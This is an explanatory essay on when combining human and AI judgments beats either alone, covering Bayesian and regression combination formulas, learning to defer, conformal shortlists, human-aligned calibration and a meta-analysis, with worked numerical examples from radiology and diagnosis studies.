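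### When one party is much better

Suppose the human's signal strength stays at 1 while the machine's varies. Two machines together have 1.08 times the signal strength of one, since √(2/1.71) is 1.08. When the machine's signal strength is about 1.39, two machines and the human-machine pair both have a signal strength of 1.50. Above that point, adding a second machine to the first helps more than adding the human. When the machine's signal strength is below about 0.79, adding a second human to the first helps more than adding the machine.

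If a person is right 80 percent of the time on a two-option question, the mixed pair passes the strict test only if the machine is right between about 75 and 88 percent of the time. Steyvers and colleagues call this a relatively narrow band. If the person and the machine were uncorrelated, the band would run from about 66 to 98 percent.

The usual definition of complementarity is far easier to meet. In the model, a mixed pair beats its better member at almost any difference in ability, but the gain becomes tiny as the difference grows. Adding our radiologist to a program with 95 percent accuracy would raise accuracy to 95.3 percent, whereas adding a second program would raise it to 96.2 percent. A gain of 0.3 points is also easy to lose, because the formula's weights have to be estimated from a limited number of past cases.

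In the model, a mixed pair is usually more accurate when the correlation is lower. The exception is when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the weaker party's signal to the stronger party's, where raising it further makes the pair more accurate. For example, at a correlation of 0.33, a human whose signal is 33 percent of the machine's adds nothing. If the human's signal is weaker than that, a higher correlation improves the pair's accuracy.

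The formula works much like noise-cancelling headphones, whose outer microphone picks up little of the music but much of the background noise, so the electronics can subtract that noise from what the listener hears. Imagine someone who can't detect tears at all but is fooled by the same blurs as the program. When this person feels sure that there is a tear, the program's score is probably too high, and the formula can correct for it. With a correlation of 0.6, this would increase the program's signal by a quarter. It would also mean treating a person's confidence as a reason to doubt their answer, which few hospitals would be comfortable with. When the person and the program are closer in ability, the practical advice is to avoid shared errors. Steyvers and colleagues recommend AI advice that is as independent of human judgment as possible, and note that this conflicts with the aim of building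 models that mimic human processing.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the more accurate party once the correlation between the two parties' errors reaches a threshold. When both parties are equally accurate, they put this threshold at roughly that shared accuracy, so two radiologists who are each 75 percent accurate and whose errors have a correlation of 0.80 would probably gain nothing by pooling their judgments.

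This can't be right. These two radiologists would disagree on 7.5 scans in 100, and each would be right on half of those. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would leave the pair at 75 percent accuracy. If the more confident radiologist were right in 60 percent of them, choosing her answer would raise that to 75.75 percent. Two equally accurate parties gain something whenever their confidence helps predict who is right in a disagreement. The paper's general formula for the threshold also has a problem. It gives 3.2 for two parties with 80 percent accuracy, but no correlation can exceed 1. The paper's data support the more modest claim that the gain is small when errors overlap heavily. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

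### The test on noisy photographs

Steyvers and colleagues tested their model on 4,800 images, made by applying four levels of distortion to 1,200 photographs. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, with at least six for every image. For the machine classifiers, they used five standard image networks of the time and retrained them on distorted images to varying degrees, so that some were worse than people and some were better.

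Image difficulty differed between people and networks, sometimes greatly. On some images, at most one of six people was right and all six had low confidence, while at least four of the five networks were right. On others, all six people were right and highly confident, while at most one network was right. The latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

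Pairs of a person and a network were often the most accurate, especially on heavily distorted images. Across 320 comparisons, which varied the distortion, the amount of retraining and the pair of networks, these mixed pairs tended to be the most accurate when the person and the network had similar accuracies, as the theory predicts. AlexNet was sometimes too inaccurate for a person paired with it to do better than two people. But in some cases, a less accurate network improved a person's accuracy more than another person did. A less accurate person also sometimes improved a network's accuracy more than a second network did.

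The researchers also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. One part corrects for habitual mix-ups, such as a tendency to call bears dogs. The accuracy of mixed pairs, averaged over the five networks, was:

| Information used in addition to the two answers | Lightest distortion | Heaviest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
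| Both | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| Both, with correction for habitual mix-ups | 93.3% | 74.8% |

On the most distorted images, asking people whether their confidence was low, medium or high added five percentage points when the formula had no other information. When the formula had all the other information, the ratings still added one point on these images and half a point on the least distorted ones. Machine confidence was more useful overall, probably because the networks gave a probability for all 16 categories while people rated only the one they chose. Still, three-level ratings take almost no effort to collect, and across all versions of the model they helped about as much as correcting for habitual mix-ups.

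These results come from pictures with clear right answers, and the model needs such pictures for training. The model also treats all people as equally able, because the data included few observations of any one person on the same images. A formula that accounted for each person's ability at the task might do better.

### Neuroscientists and language models

The Bayesian model is slow to run and hard to extend beyond two parties. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of two outcomes. When there are two options, each party's confidence counts as positive if it chose the first and negative if it chose the second. The formula multiplies each signed confidence by a weight learned from past cases, adds the results and a constant, and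 converts the total *t* into a probability that the first option is right, 1 / (1 + e^−t).

For example, suppose a person chooses the first option with confidence 0.4 and a machine chooses the second with confidence 0.9. If the person's weight is 2, the machine's is 1 and the constant is zero, the total is 0.8 − 0.9, or −0.1. The first option then has a 48 percent probability of being right, so the formula selects the machine's answer. Each additional party adds a term. In the paper's 2024 preprint, Yáñez and colleagues reported that the method took seconds on a desktop computer, while the Bayesian model would have taken 12 to 13 days.

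Their main test was forecasting the results of neuroscience studies. Each question showed a published abstract alongside a version with altered results, and the task was to pick the real one. The researchers used 503 judgments from 171 neuroscientists, most of whom saw only three of the 100 questions. The machines were three versions of Llama 2, a language model released in 2023. Each model's answer was the abstract whose text it predicted better, and the size of the difference served as its confidence.

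The language models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, so improving on the models was the harder half of the strict test. Adding a human improved every team of one or more models. Pairs of a human and a language model also beat pairs of two different language models, although there were only three pairs of each kind.

Here, teams with a human reliably beat teams without one only when the formula used each party's confidence as well as its answers. On the noisy photographs, ignoring confidence did no harm. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the networks giving nearly every answer a high probability. The result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that machine confidence added several points on the same photographs. The difference may lie in how the two formulas use the networks' probabilities, so a particular formula won't necessarily benefit from having confidence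 ratings.

Yáñez and colleagues chose questions on which humans and models performed similarly, and models that were not the best available, because they expected complementarity to be harder to achieve when one partner was far better. Their results therefore show what a formula can do under these favourable conditions, but not that neuroscientists would still help the much stronger models of late 2026.

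### Doctors and language models

Medical diagnosis differs because there are thousands of possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform for doctors, with 40,762 responses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each response was a diagnosis or a ranked list of diagnoses. Software matched different names for the same disease to a standard medical vocabulary.

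Their formula uses ranks instead of confidence. A diagnosis gets 1 point for being first on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The formula multiplies the points from each list by a weight for its source, then adds up the points for each diagnosis. Each language model had its own weight, learned from a fifth of the cases, while all physicians shared one. Suppose a doctor lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second, and a model lists pneumonia first, heart failure second and the clot third. With equal weights, pneumonia gets 1.5 points and the clot 1.33, so pneumonia comes first on the joint list.

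Four of the five models beat the average physician, and a combination of all five beat 85 percent of physicians. Adding a single physician still improved every model. Individual models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases. In 30 to 38 percent of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, most often in first place. A physician could therefore supply a correct diagnosis that the model had missed in at least 10 of every 100 cases.

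If the model has more weight than a single physician, the physician's first choice can top the joint list only if the model listed it too. A diagnosis the model missed can still make the joint top five, which is useful if another doctor will review the list. With several physicians, their combined points can also put it first.

Groups of five physicians listed the right diagnosis in 55 to 65 percent of the cases that a model missed, while the models listed it in only 17 to 32 percent of the cases that these groups missed. Even so, groups of physicians did better when one of the two best models replaced one of their members.

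The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes the results to errors that cancel out. More precisely, wrong diagnoses scatter across a huge number of possibilities while right ones accumulate. Two language models were more likely to agree on a wrong first choice than a physician and a model were. Agreement between a human and a model is therefore better evidence than agreement between two models, particularly in a task where two parties are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer by chance. The knee scans don't have this advantage because they offer only two options.

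Zöller and colleagues think the gains they found are probably an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very common ones, and physicians did worse on these cases than error rates in ordinary practice would suggest. The study also simulated groups by combining existing responses, so no doctor had to accept the joint answer. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them gained the least from human help.

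### A larger gap in ability

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of questions and uses a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues recruited more than 420 members of the public and tested combinations on 952 questions, including logic puzzles, graduate-level science, reading long documents and spotting deception by an AI. For each question, they took the most common of several human answers and the most common of 20 answers from the model, then chose between the two using rules based on confidence.

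The humans were right on 49.9 percent of questions and the model on 68.9 percent. The best rule for combining their judgments reached 69.3 percent, about four more questions than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from no gain.

The difference in ability partly limited the gain, since the humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. But a rule that always chose correctly between them would have gained all 8.9 points, and this one gained 0.4, mostly because it could not identify those questions. The researchers had calibrated the model's confidence, but it was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception questions it distinguished them no better than chance. Even calibrated confidence does not guarantee that combining judgments will help. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a no-free-lunch theorem by Peng and colleagues,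 which implies that any nontrivial fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities can sometimes do worse than the worse party.

The participants were not experts, and a physicist would presumably have helped more with the physics questions. Deception was the most promising area. On one set of deception questions, the humans were slightly more accurate than the model (83.3 percent versus 81.7 percent). They were better at noticing attempts at social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. A rule that sent each kind of question to whichever was better at it might do much better than a rule based on confidence.

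### Conditions without a model

The formulas of Steyvers and colleagues depend on assumptions about how scores vary, and real judgments may not fit them. Campagner and colleagues therefore look for conditions that hold for any two parties and any way of combining their answers. Their most general theorem extends the count of good and bad overrides to teams that sometimes reject an answer both parties gave. The extended count adds the shared mistakes the team corrected and subtracts the correct shared answers it abandoned. The team beats its AI if the total is positive.

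In one of their clinical studies, endoscopists made 10,580 judgments about growths in the bowel. They overrode the AI correctly 954 times and incorrectly 251 times. They also corrected 245 mistakes they had shared with the AI and abandoned 173 correct shared answers. Subtracting the losses from the gains leaves 775, which is how many more judgments the team got right than the AI.

The theorem is correct, but it does little more than subtract the AI's right answers from the team's, which leaves these four numbers. A hospital could use them to see where a team gains and loses accuracy, but only after it has the team's final decisions and the true answers. Steyvers and colleagues make riskier assumptions, which let them make predictions about a pair that has never worked together.

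Campagner and colleagues also propose a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In the three studies that achieved complementarity, the doctors were indeed more accurate than the AI, by one to four percentage points. But judging by the published counts, doctors in the other four studies don't seem to have been too passive. They kept their own answer in 68 to 87 percent of disagreements, compared with 47 to 73 percent in the three successful studies. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer at least 84 percent of the time. The problem was that they also kept it in 59 to 84 percent of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong. A more accurate AI produces more such cases, so the same stubbornness leads to more errors.

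## What must be known before two judgments can safely be combined?

The formula of Steyvers and colleagues needs past cases that show how strongly the person's errors correlate with the AI's. Without such records, a hospital can go wrong by relying on calibration alone, whether it averages two calibrated probabilities or follows the more confident party. The 20 cases below show how this can happen. Each is positive or negative, and two parties, A and B, each give a probability that it is positive.

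| Number of cases | A's probability | B's probability | How many are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

A gives ten cases a probability of 0.9, and nine of them are positive. A gives another ten a probability of 0.3, and three of them are positive, so A is perfectly calibrated. If A calls a case positive whenever the probability is above one half, A is right on nine of the first ten and seven of the second ten, or 80 percent overall. The same is true of B.

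The two parties agree on 18 of the 20 cases and are right on 15 of those. In each of the other two cases, the average probability is 0.6 and the more confident party gives 0.9, so averaging and deferring to the more confident party both call the case positive. Both cases are negative, so accuracy falls to 75 percent, below that of either party alone. Someone who knew that the cases they disagree on are always negative would reach 85 percent.

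Calling every disagreement negative is not a safe rule either. Suppose instead that both disputed cases are positive, that one of the nine cases rated 0.9 by both parties is negative, and that only two of the nine rated 0.3 by both are positive. A and B give exactly the same probabilities as before, and each is still calibrated and 80 percent accurate, but averaging is now 85 percent accurate and calling disagreements negative is 75 percent accurate. We need the true answers to cases that both parties have judged to know which situation we are in, because the probabilities are the same in both.

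### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that the problem is not specific to these rules. Their theorem covers two or more parties who give calibrated probabilities for a yes-or-no question, and any deterministic rule that turns those probabilities into an answer. Suppose the rule is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible situation. Then there is one particular party whose answer the rule always gives, as long as every party's probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. (If that party's probability is exactly one half, the rule must give the same answer every time.)

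The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of 1, because that party is always right and the rule can safely follow them. A party who gives 0.95 may be right far less often than that when someone else disagrees. In the table, when A gives 0.9, A is right every time B agrees and wrong the one time B doesn't. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other only overrules obvious mistakes.

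The proof constructs a situation in which any other rule does badly. Averaging, for example, says yes when A gives 0.3 and B gives 0.9, although A alone would say no. In the constructed situation, 70 negative cases receive these two probabilities. A cannot tell them apart from 30 positive cases and gives 0.3 to all 100. B cannot tell them apart from 630 other positive cases and gives 0.9 to all 700. Each party is certain and right about the cases that confuse only the other, so both are calibrated. Averaging gets the 70 negative cases wrong, as B does, while A gets only the 30 positive cases wrong. If we add a second set of cases with the roles of A and B reversed, averaging makes 140 errors in 1,460 cases and each party makes 100.

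The same construction works wherever a rule goes against one of the parties, with the numbers of cases adjusted to fit the probabilities. So a rule that sometimes goes against A and sometimes against B will be worse than both in some situation. The only way to avoid this is to always follow the same party.

This worst-case result does not show that averaging usually fails. It also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. If we measure the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative), averaging is never worse than the worse party. In the 20 cases, averaging reduces the mean squared error from 0.150 to 0.141, even though it also lowers accuracy.

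Peng and colleagues identify two features that allow other methods to succeed. One is independence between the judgments, which Condorcet's theorem assumes but nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI. The other is learning from cases that both have judged, which can be done in several ways.

### Learning when to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in 2018, which trains a program to account for the person's mistakes when learning which cases to pass to them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the earlier training method can fail to find the best deferral rule even with unlimited data. When they adapted that method to a set of photographs, the program learned never to defer.

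The best rule is to pass a case to the person if their chance of being right on cases like it is at least as high as the program's probability for its own best answer. To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag give a neural network one extra output, "defer", next to the possible answers. The network converts its outputs into shares that add up to one. Training then minimises the following loss over past cases, where *y* is the correct answer and *m* is the person's:

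loss = −log(share for *y*) − [*m* = *y*] · log(share for "defer")

The bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The network can always reduce the loss by giving the correct answer a larger share. It can also reduce the loss by giving "defer" a larger share, but only on cases the person got right.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the share for each answer approaches its probability divided by 1 + *c*, and the share for "defer" approaches *c* / (1 + *c*), where *c* is the person's chance of being right. Suppose that, among scans like the current one, 70 percent show a tear and the radiologist reads 80 percent correctly. The shares are then 0.39 for a tear, 0.17 for no tear and 0.44 for "defer", which is the largest, so the scan goes to the radiologist. If she read only 60 percent correctly, the program would decide.

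A simpler method is to train the program alone, estimate the person's accuracy separately and compare the person's accuracy with the program's. Doing both together works better when data are scarce, because the program doesn't have to be good at what the person already does well. In one test, a simulated expert recognised five of ten categories of photograph perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1 percent accuracy, compared with 62.3 percent for the separate method.

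Mozannar and Sontag also simulated an average person by drawing at random from about 50 people's labels for each image. This simulated person was right 95.2 percent of the time. With joint training, the team reached 96.3 percent, and the program handled about half of the images with 99.2 percent accuracy. The separate method reached 95.1 percent, so giving every image to the person would have been at least as accurate.

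Good average accuracy can also hide a bias against one group. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, the program alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. The simulated expert's gap was only 3 points. When the separate method divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 45 points, and joint training did not do much better.

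*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the 2020 loss and its successors may fail to find a perfect deferral rule even when the network could represent one. Adding experts can also make the classifier less accurate. In a test with redundant simulated experts in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), one existing method's own classifier fell from 83 percent accuracy with 8 experts to 68 percent with 32. The paper proposes a loss that trains the classifier and the choice of expert separately, to keep additional experts from interfering with the classifier.

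### Cases an algorithm cannot tell apart

Deferral ignores the person's judgment on every case the program keeps. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use that judgment wherever it adds something. They start with a class of algorithms that a hospital could realistically use and look for groups of patients in which none of them helps to predict the outcome. They call a group indistinguishable if the absolute covariance between the outcome and each algorithm's predictions is at most a small number α.

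Alur and colleagues' method divides all patients into such groups. Within each group, it uses past cases to fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment. If the expert's judgment has no linear relationship with the outcome in a group, the formula gives it no weight there. They prove that the formula's mean squared error in each group is lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least 4C² − 2α, where C is the covariance between the expert's judgment and the outcome in that group.

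In a test of the idea, eight leading algorithms and three radiologists checked 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were about as good as the algorithms. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 patients, and the radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 percent of the patients in that group who didn't have one.

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group. This holds for their correlation measure, which is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same diagnosis, but hardly for accuracy. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung. The algorithms diagnosed one in every patient, so they were right about 106, while the radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. Letting a radiologist decide would have gained at most one correct diagnosis and could have lost nine.

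The radiologists could contribute a better probability. When the first radiologist reported a collapse, 79 percent of the patients had one, compared with 49 percent when the radiologist did not. That difference could matter if treatment is risky and a doctor wants to be well above 50 percent sure. But some of it may come from habits that radiologists share rather than from knowledge about the lungs. The "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so shared habits would also look like information the algorithms lacked.

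### Narrowing the options

In the methods described so far, a formula either makes the final choice or decides who makes it. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead have the person choose from a shortlist of answers provided by the program, which they call a prediction set. The person no longer has to judge when to trust the program.

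The shortlist comes from a technique called conformal prediction. The researchers take a set of past pictures with known categories and record the probability that a classifier gave to the correct category of each. They then choose a cut-off that, for example, 95 percent of those probabilities reach, with a small correction for the limited number of pictures. For a new picture, the shortlist contains every category whose probability reaches the cut-off, so it includes the correct one about 95 percent of the time. With a lower cut-off, the shortlist omits the correct category less often, but it is longer and the choice is harder.

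The best cut-off depends on how well people choose from the resulting lists, which must be measured. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, reduce the number of trials needed by assuming, plausibly, that anyone who finds the right answer in a long list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. A single response then provides information about many cut-offs.

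They tested such lists with 2,751 people and the distorted photographs from the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The classifier was right on 84.8 percent of the pictures and people alone on 76.0 percent. Some participants could choose only from the list, while others could also give an answer outside it. Those limited to the list were more accurate at every competitive cut-off, which suggests people were not good at recognising when the list was wrong.

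For the knee scans, using a shortlist is the same as deferral because there are only two possible answers. If the list contains one answer, the program has made the decision, and if it contains both, the radiologist gets no help.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a series of linked decisions. Participants played a game in which fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles, and at each step they chose one burning tile to extinguish. An AI trained on the game gave every burning tile a value. The algorithm rescales these values from 0 for the worst tile to 1 for the best, then adds the same small random amount to every tile except the best. The player may choose the best tile or any other whose value is now within ε of 1. Raising ε from 0 to 1 widens the choice from, almost always, the best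 tile alone to every burning tile.

The algorithm then searches for the ε that gives players the best results:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves.
2. Have people play several games with ε set to the midpoint of each interval, and average their results.
3. Discard any interval whose average falls short of the best by more than a set margin.
4. Cut the remaining intervals in half, halve the margin, increase the number of games per interval and return to step 2.
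5. When the budget of games runs out, use the midpoint with the best average in the last round.

The search relies on the small random amount to make the players' average result change smoothly with ε. Without it, the result at a midpoint might be of little use for judging the rest of the interval. The margin in step 3 depends on a preset limit on how fast the average can change.

In the test, 1,600 people played 16,000 games at many values of ε. With ε around 0.1, they lost roughly 30 percent less forest than people playing without help and 2 percent less than the AI playing alone. This is complementarity under unfavourable conditions, because the AI was much better than unaided people. But the researchers chose the best ε after seeing the results for all of them, so the small advantage over the AI may be partly luck. They also tested the search on the recorded games rather than with new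 players.

In principle, the best ε cannot do worse than either party alone, because ε ranges from almost complete control by the AI to complete control by the person. This is consistent with the theorem of Peng and colleagues, which applies to rules fixed in advance, because here the amount of freedom people get depends on how well they did with it.

### Confidence that takes account of the person's own

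Most AI systems show a person a single answer with a confidence level, which the person must then combine with their own view. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that calibrated confidence can make this impossible for a sensible person, defined as someone who becomes more inclined to say yes whenever their own confidence in a yes, or the AI's, goes up.

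Suppose the program mistakes the scars of old operations for tears, while the radiologist recognises the scars and is unsure what lies beneath. For 80 scans, the numbers of torn knees might be:

| | Program gives 60% for a tear | Program gives 80% for a tear |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist unsure | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Radiologist fairly sure of a tear | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The program is perfectly calibrated, since 24 of the 40 scans in the first column and 32 of the 40 in the second show tears. The radiologist's confidence is informative too. But when she is unsure, the best decision is to report a tear if the program puts the chance of one at 60 percent and no tear if it puts the chance at 80 percent. If she treats higher confidence from the program as stronger evidence of a tear, the best she can do is report a tear every time, which is right for 56 scans, compared with 58 under the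 best decisions.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore want the AI's confidence to be informative given the person's own. They call the AI's confidence human-aligned if the true chance that the answer is yes never falls when the person's confidence in a yes, the AI's, or both rise. The term refers to confidence, not shared values. They prove that a sensible person can then make the best decisions the two confidences allow.

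One way to achieve this is to calibrate the program separately for each level of the person's confidence. When the radiologist is unsure, the program would show 80 percent in place of 60, and 40 percent in place of 80. The hospital needs past cases that record both confidences and the true answer, and the radiologist must state her confidence before she sees the program's. The drawback is that the new number already combines her confidence with the program's, so her best response is to follow it.

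The 2023 paper used existing data from 471 people who had AI advice on four tasks. People with advice did better than the AI on only one task, recognising cities from photographs, which was also the task with the best-aligned confidence. Because the tasks differ in many other ways, this comparison can't show whether better alignment was the cause. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) followed up with an experiment on 703 people.

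Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards contained too few reds when the pile had more reds than the AI's probability implied, and too many when it had fewer. When people's first guess was not the best, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

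That comparison is imperfect because the groups saw different selections of cards and were misled in different games. A fourth group provides a better test of the remedy, because it saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with the AI's probabilities recalibrated for each level of the person's confidence. Recalibration improved people's final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. It removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a more thorough version might help more.

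Alignment should also make it easier to learn from experience, according to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026). If a person has 4 levels of confidence and an AI has 100, there are 400 combinations, and without alignment the person may need to learn the right decision for each. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence, above which the AI's confidence justifies a yes. Ignoring constant factors, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with the best rule, grows at least as fast as √(400*T*) in the worst case without alignment, and no faster than √(4*T* log *T*) with it. Both results assume that the person learns the true answer after every decision, but a bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

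### Exchanging predictions until they agree

A person and an AI could also exchange probabilities, revising them after each message, until they agree. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people with the same starting assumptions must agree once their current probabilities are common knowledge. Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2025), replace perfect rationality with the more realistic condition that each party's probabilities be calibrated even after taking into account what the other has just said.

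Such an exchange has to end. If the person's new probability meets this condition, its mean squared error is lower than that of the AI's last probability by the mean squared difference between the two. So if they still differ by at least 0.1 on at least 10 percent of cases, each message lowers the error by at least 0.001. A calibrated probability never has a mean squared error above 0.25, so differences this large cannot last for more than 250 messages. When the parties agree, their joint probability has a mean squared error no higher than that of the probabilities they started with, apart from the small differences that remain.

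In the 20 cases at the start, one message from A to B would be enough. When A gives 0.9, B should move to 1 if B's own probability was 0.9 and to 0 if it was 0.3. The pair would then be right 85 percent of the time. But B can only do this by knowing which outcomes followed each combination of probabilities in the past, so the exchange does not remove the need to learn how the two judgments jointly relate to the outcome.

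Agreement does not guarantee that the parties have used everything they know. Suppose two people each see a different coin and have to say whether both coins show the same side. Each gives a probability of 50 percent, so they agree immediately, even though they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. The parties can also agree without the required calibration. A person who always adopts the AI's estimate will agree with it after one message, and the pair will be as accurate as the AI alone.

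## Do people who get AI advice outperform both themselves and the AI?

In most workplaces, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, rather than a formula combining the two judgments, so any gain depends on how well people use advice. The experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* gave people a fair chance to achieve a gain. It used questions chosen so that the AI was about as accurate as the participants and each had something to contribute.

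Online workers, about 100 in each version of each task, judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 four-option questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some worked alone. The rest saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had written. Everyone learned the right answer after each question and earned more for being accurate.

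On all three tasks, people with the AI's help beat both the AI and people working alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data and give these averages for all the kinds of advice together:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 97.8% |
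| LSAT questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85.5% |

People with AI help outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Their gain over the better of the two was between 21 and 38 percent of what it would have been if they had always sided with whichever was right.

People who saw explanations were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, even when an expert had written the explanation. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so the gains in accuracy when the AI was right and the losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did about 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on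 this task and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30 percent of participants on the book reviews reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11 percent on the LSAT.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that correct AI advice raised accuracy by 6 points on the book reviews, 11 on the beer reviews and 25 on the LSAT, while wrong advice lowered it by 11, 13 and 14 points. On all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The advice still improved accuracy overall because the AI was usually right. If it had been right on fewer than about 63 percent of the book reviews, and people had reacted to its advice in the same way, they would have done better without it.

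Participants also differed widely in how much they deferred to the AI. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, these differences were nearly as large as the differences in their judgment. Someone who did well with this AI by following it closely could do badly with a less accurate one.

Finally, the result might depend on the particular questions. Riedl and Weidmann estimated how far people with AI help would beat the better party on other questions of the same kind. The advantage remained for the book reviews (3.6 points, 95 percent interval 1.0 to 6.6) and the beer reviews (4.8 points, 1.0 to 7.2). For the LSAT it was 4.2 points, but with only 20 questions the interval ran from −2.1 to 9.9, so the advantage could be due to the choice of questions.

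### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for every experiment published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. They found 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers.

These experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy, size of error and quality, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Suppose radiologists average 80 percent alone and 83 percent with a program's advice, the program alone scores 85 percent, and the standard deviation is 10 points. Then *g* for the radiologists with advice is 0.3 compared with the radiologists alone and −0.2 compared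 with the program alone.

Across the 370 results, people with AI advice did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64, a medium to large gain. But they did slightly worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone, with an average *g* of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So advice generally helped people, but on average, relying on the better of the two alone would have given better results.

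The average conceals a great deal. The researchers estimate that about 98 percent of the variation in the comparisons with the better party came from real differences between results, not from sampling error. They tested several possible reasons for these differences:

| Experiments in which... | Average *g* compared with the better party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
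| the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| people chose among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| people created something, such as a text or image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| the person and the AI had separate parts of the task | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

Results differed most by whether the person or the AI performed better alone. For example, one paper tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, which is less than the AI's own score. On images of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI.

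Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but a similar pattern would appear even if everyone were equally good at judging, because people who are worse at the task are right less often when they disagree with the AI. If people's errors on the hotel reviews were independent of the AI's, the AI would be right in 69 percent of their disagreements, so people would have had to overrule it very selectively to gain anything.

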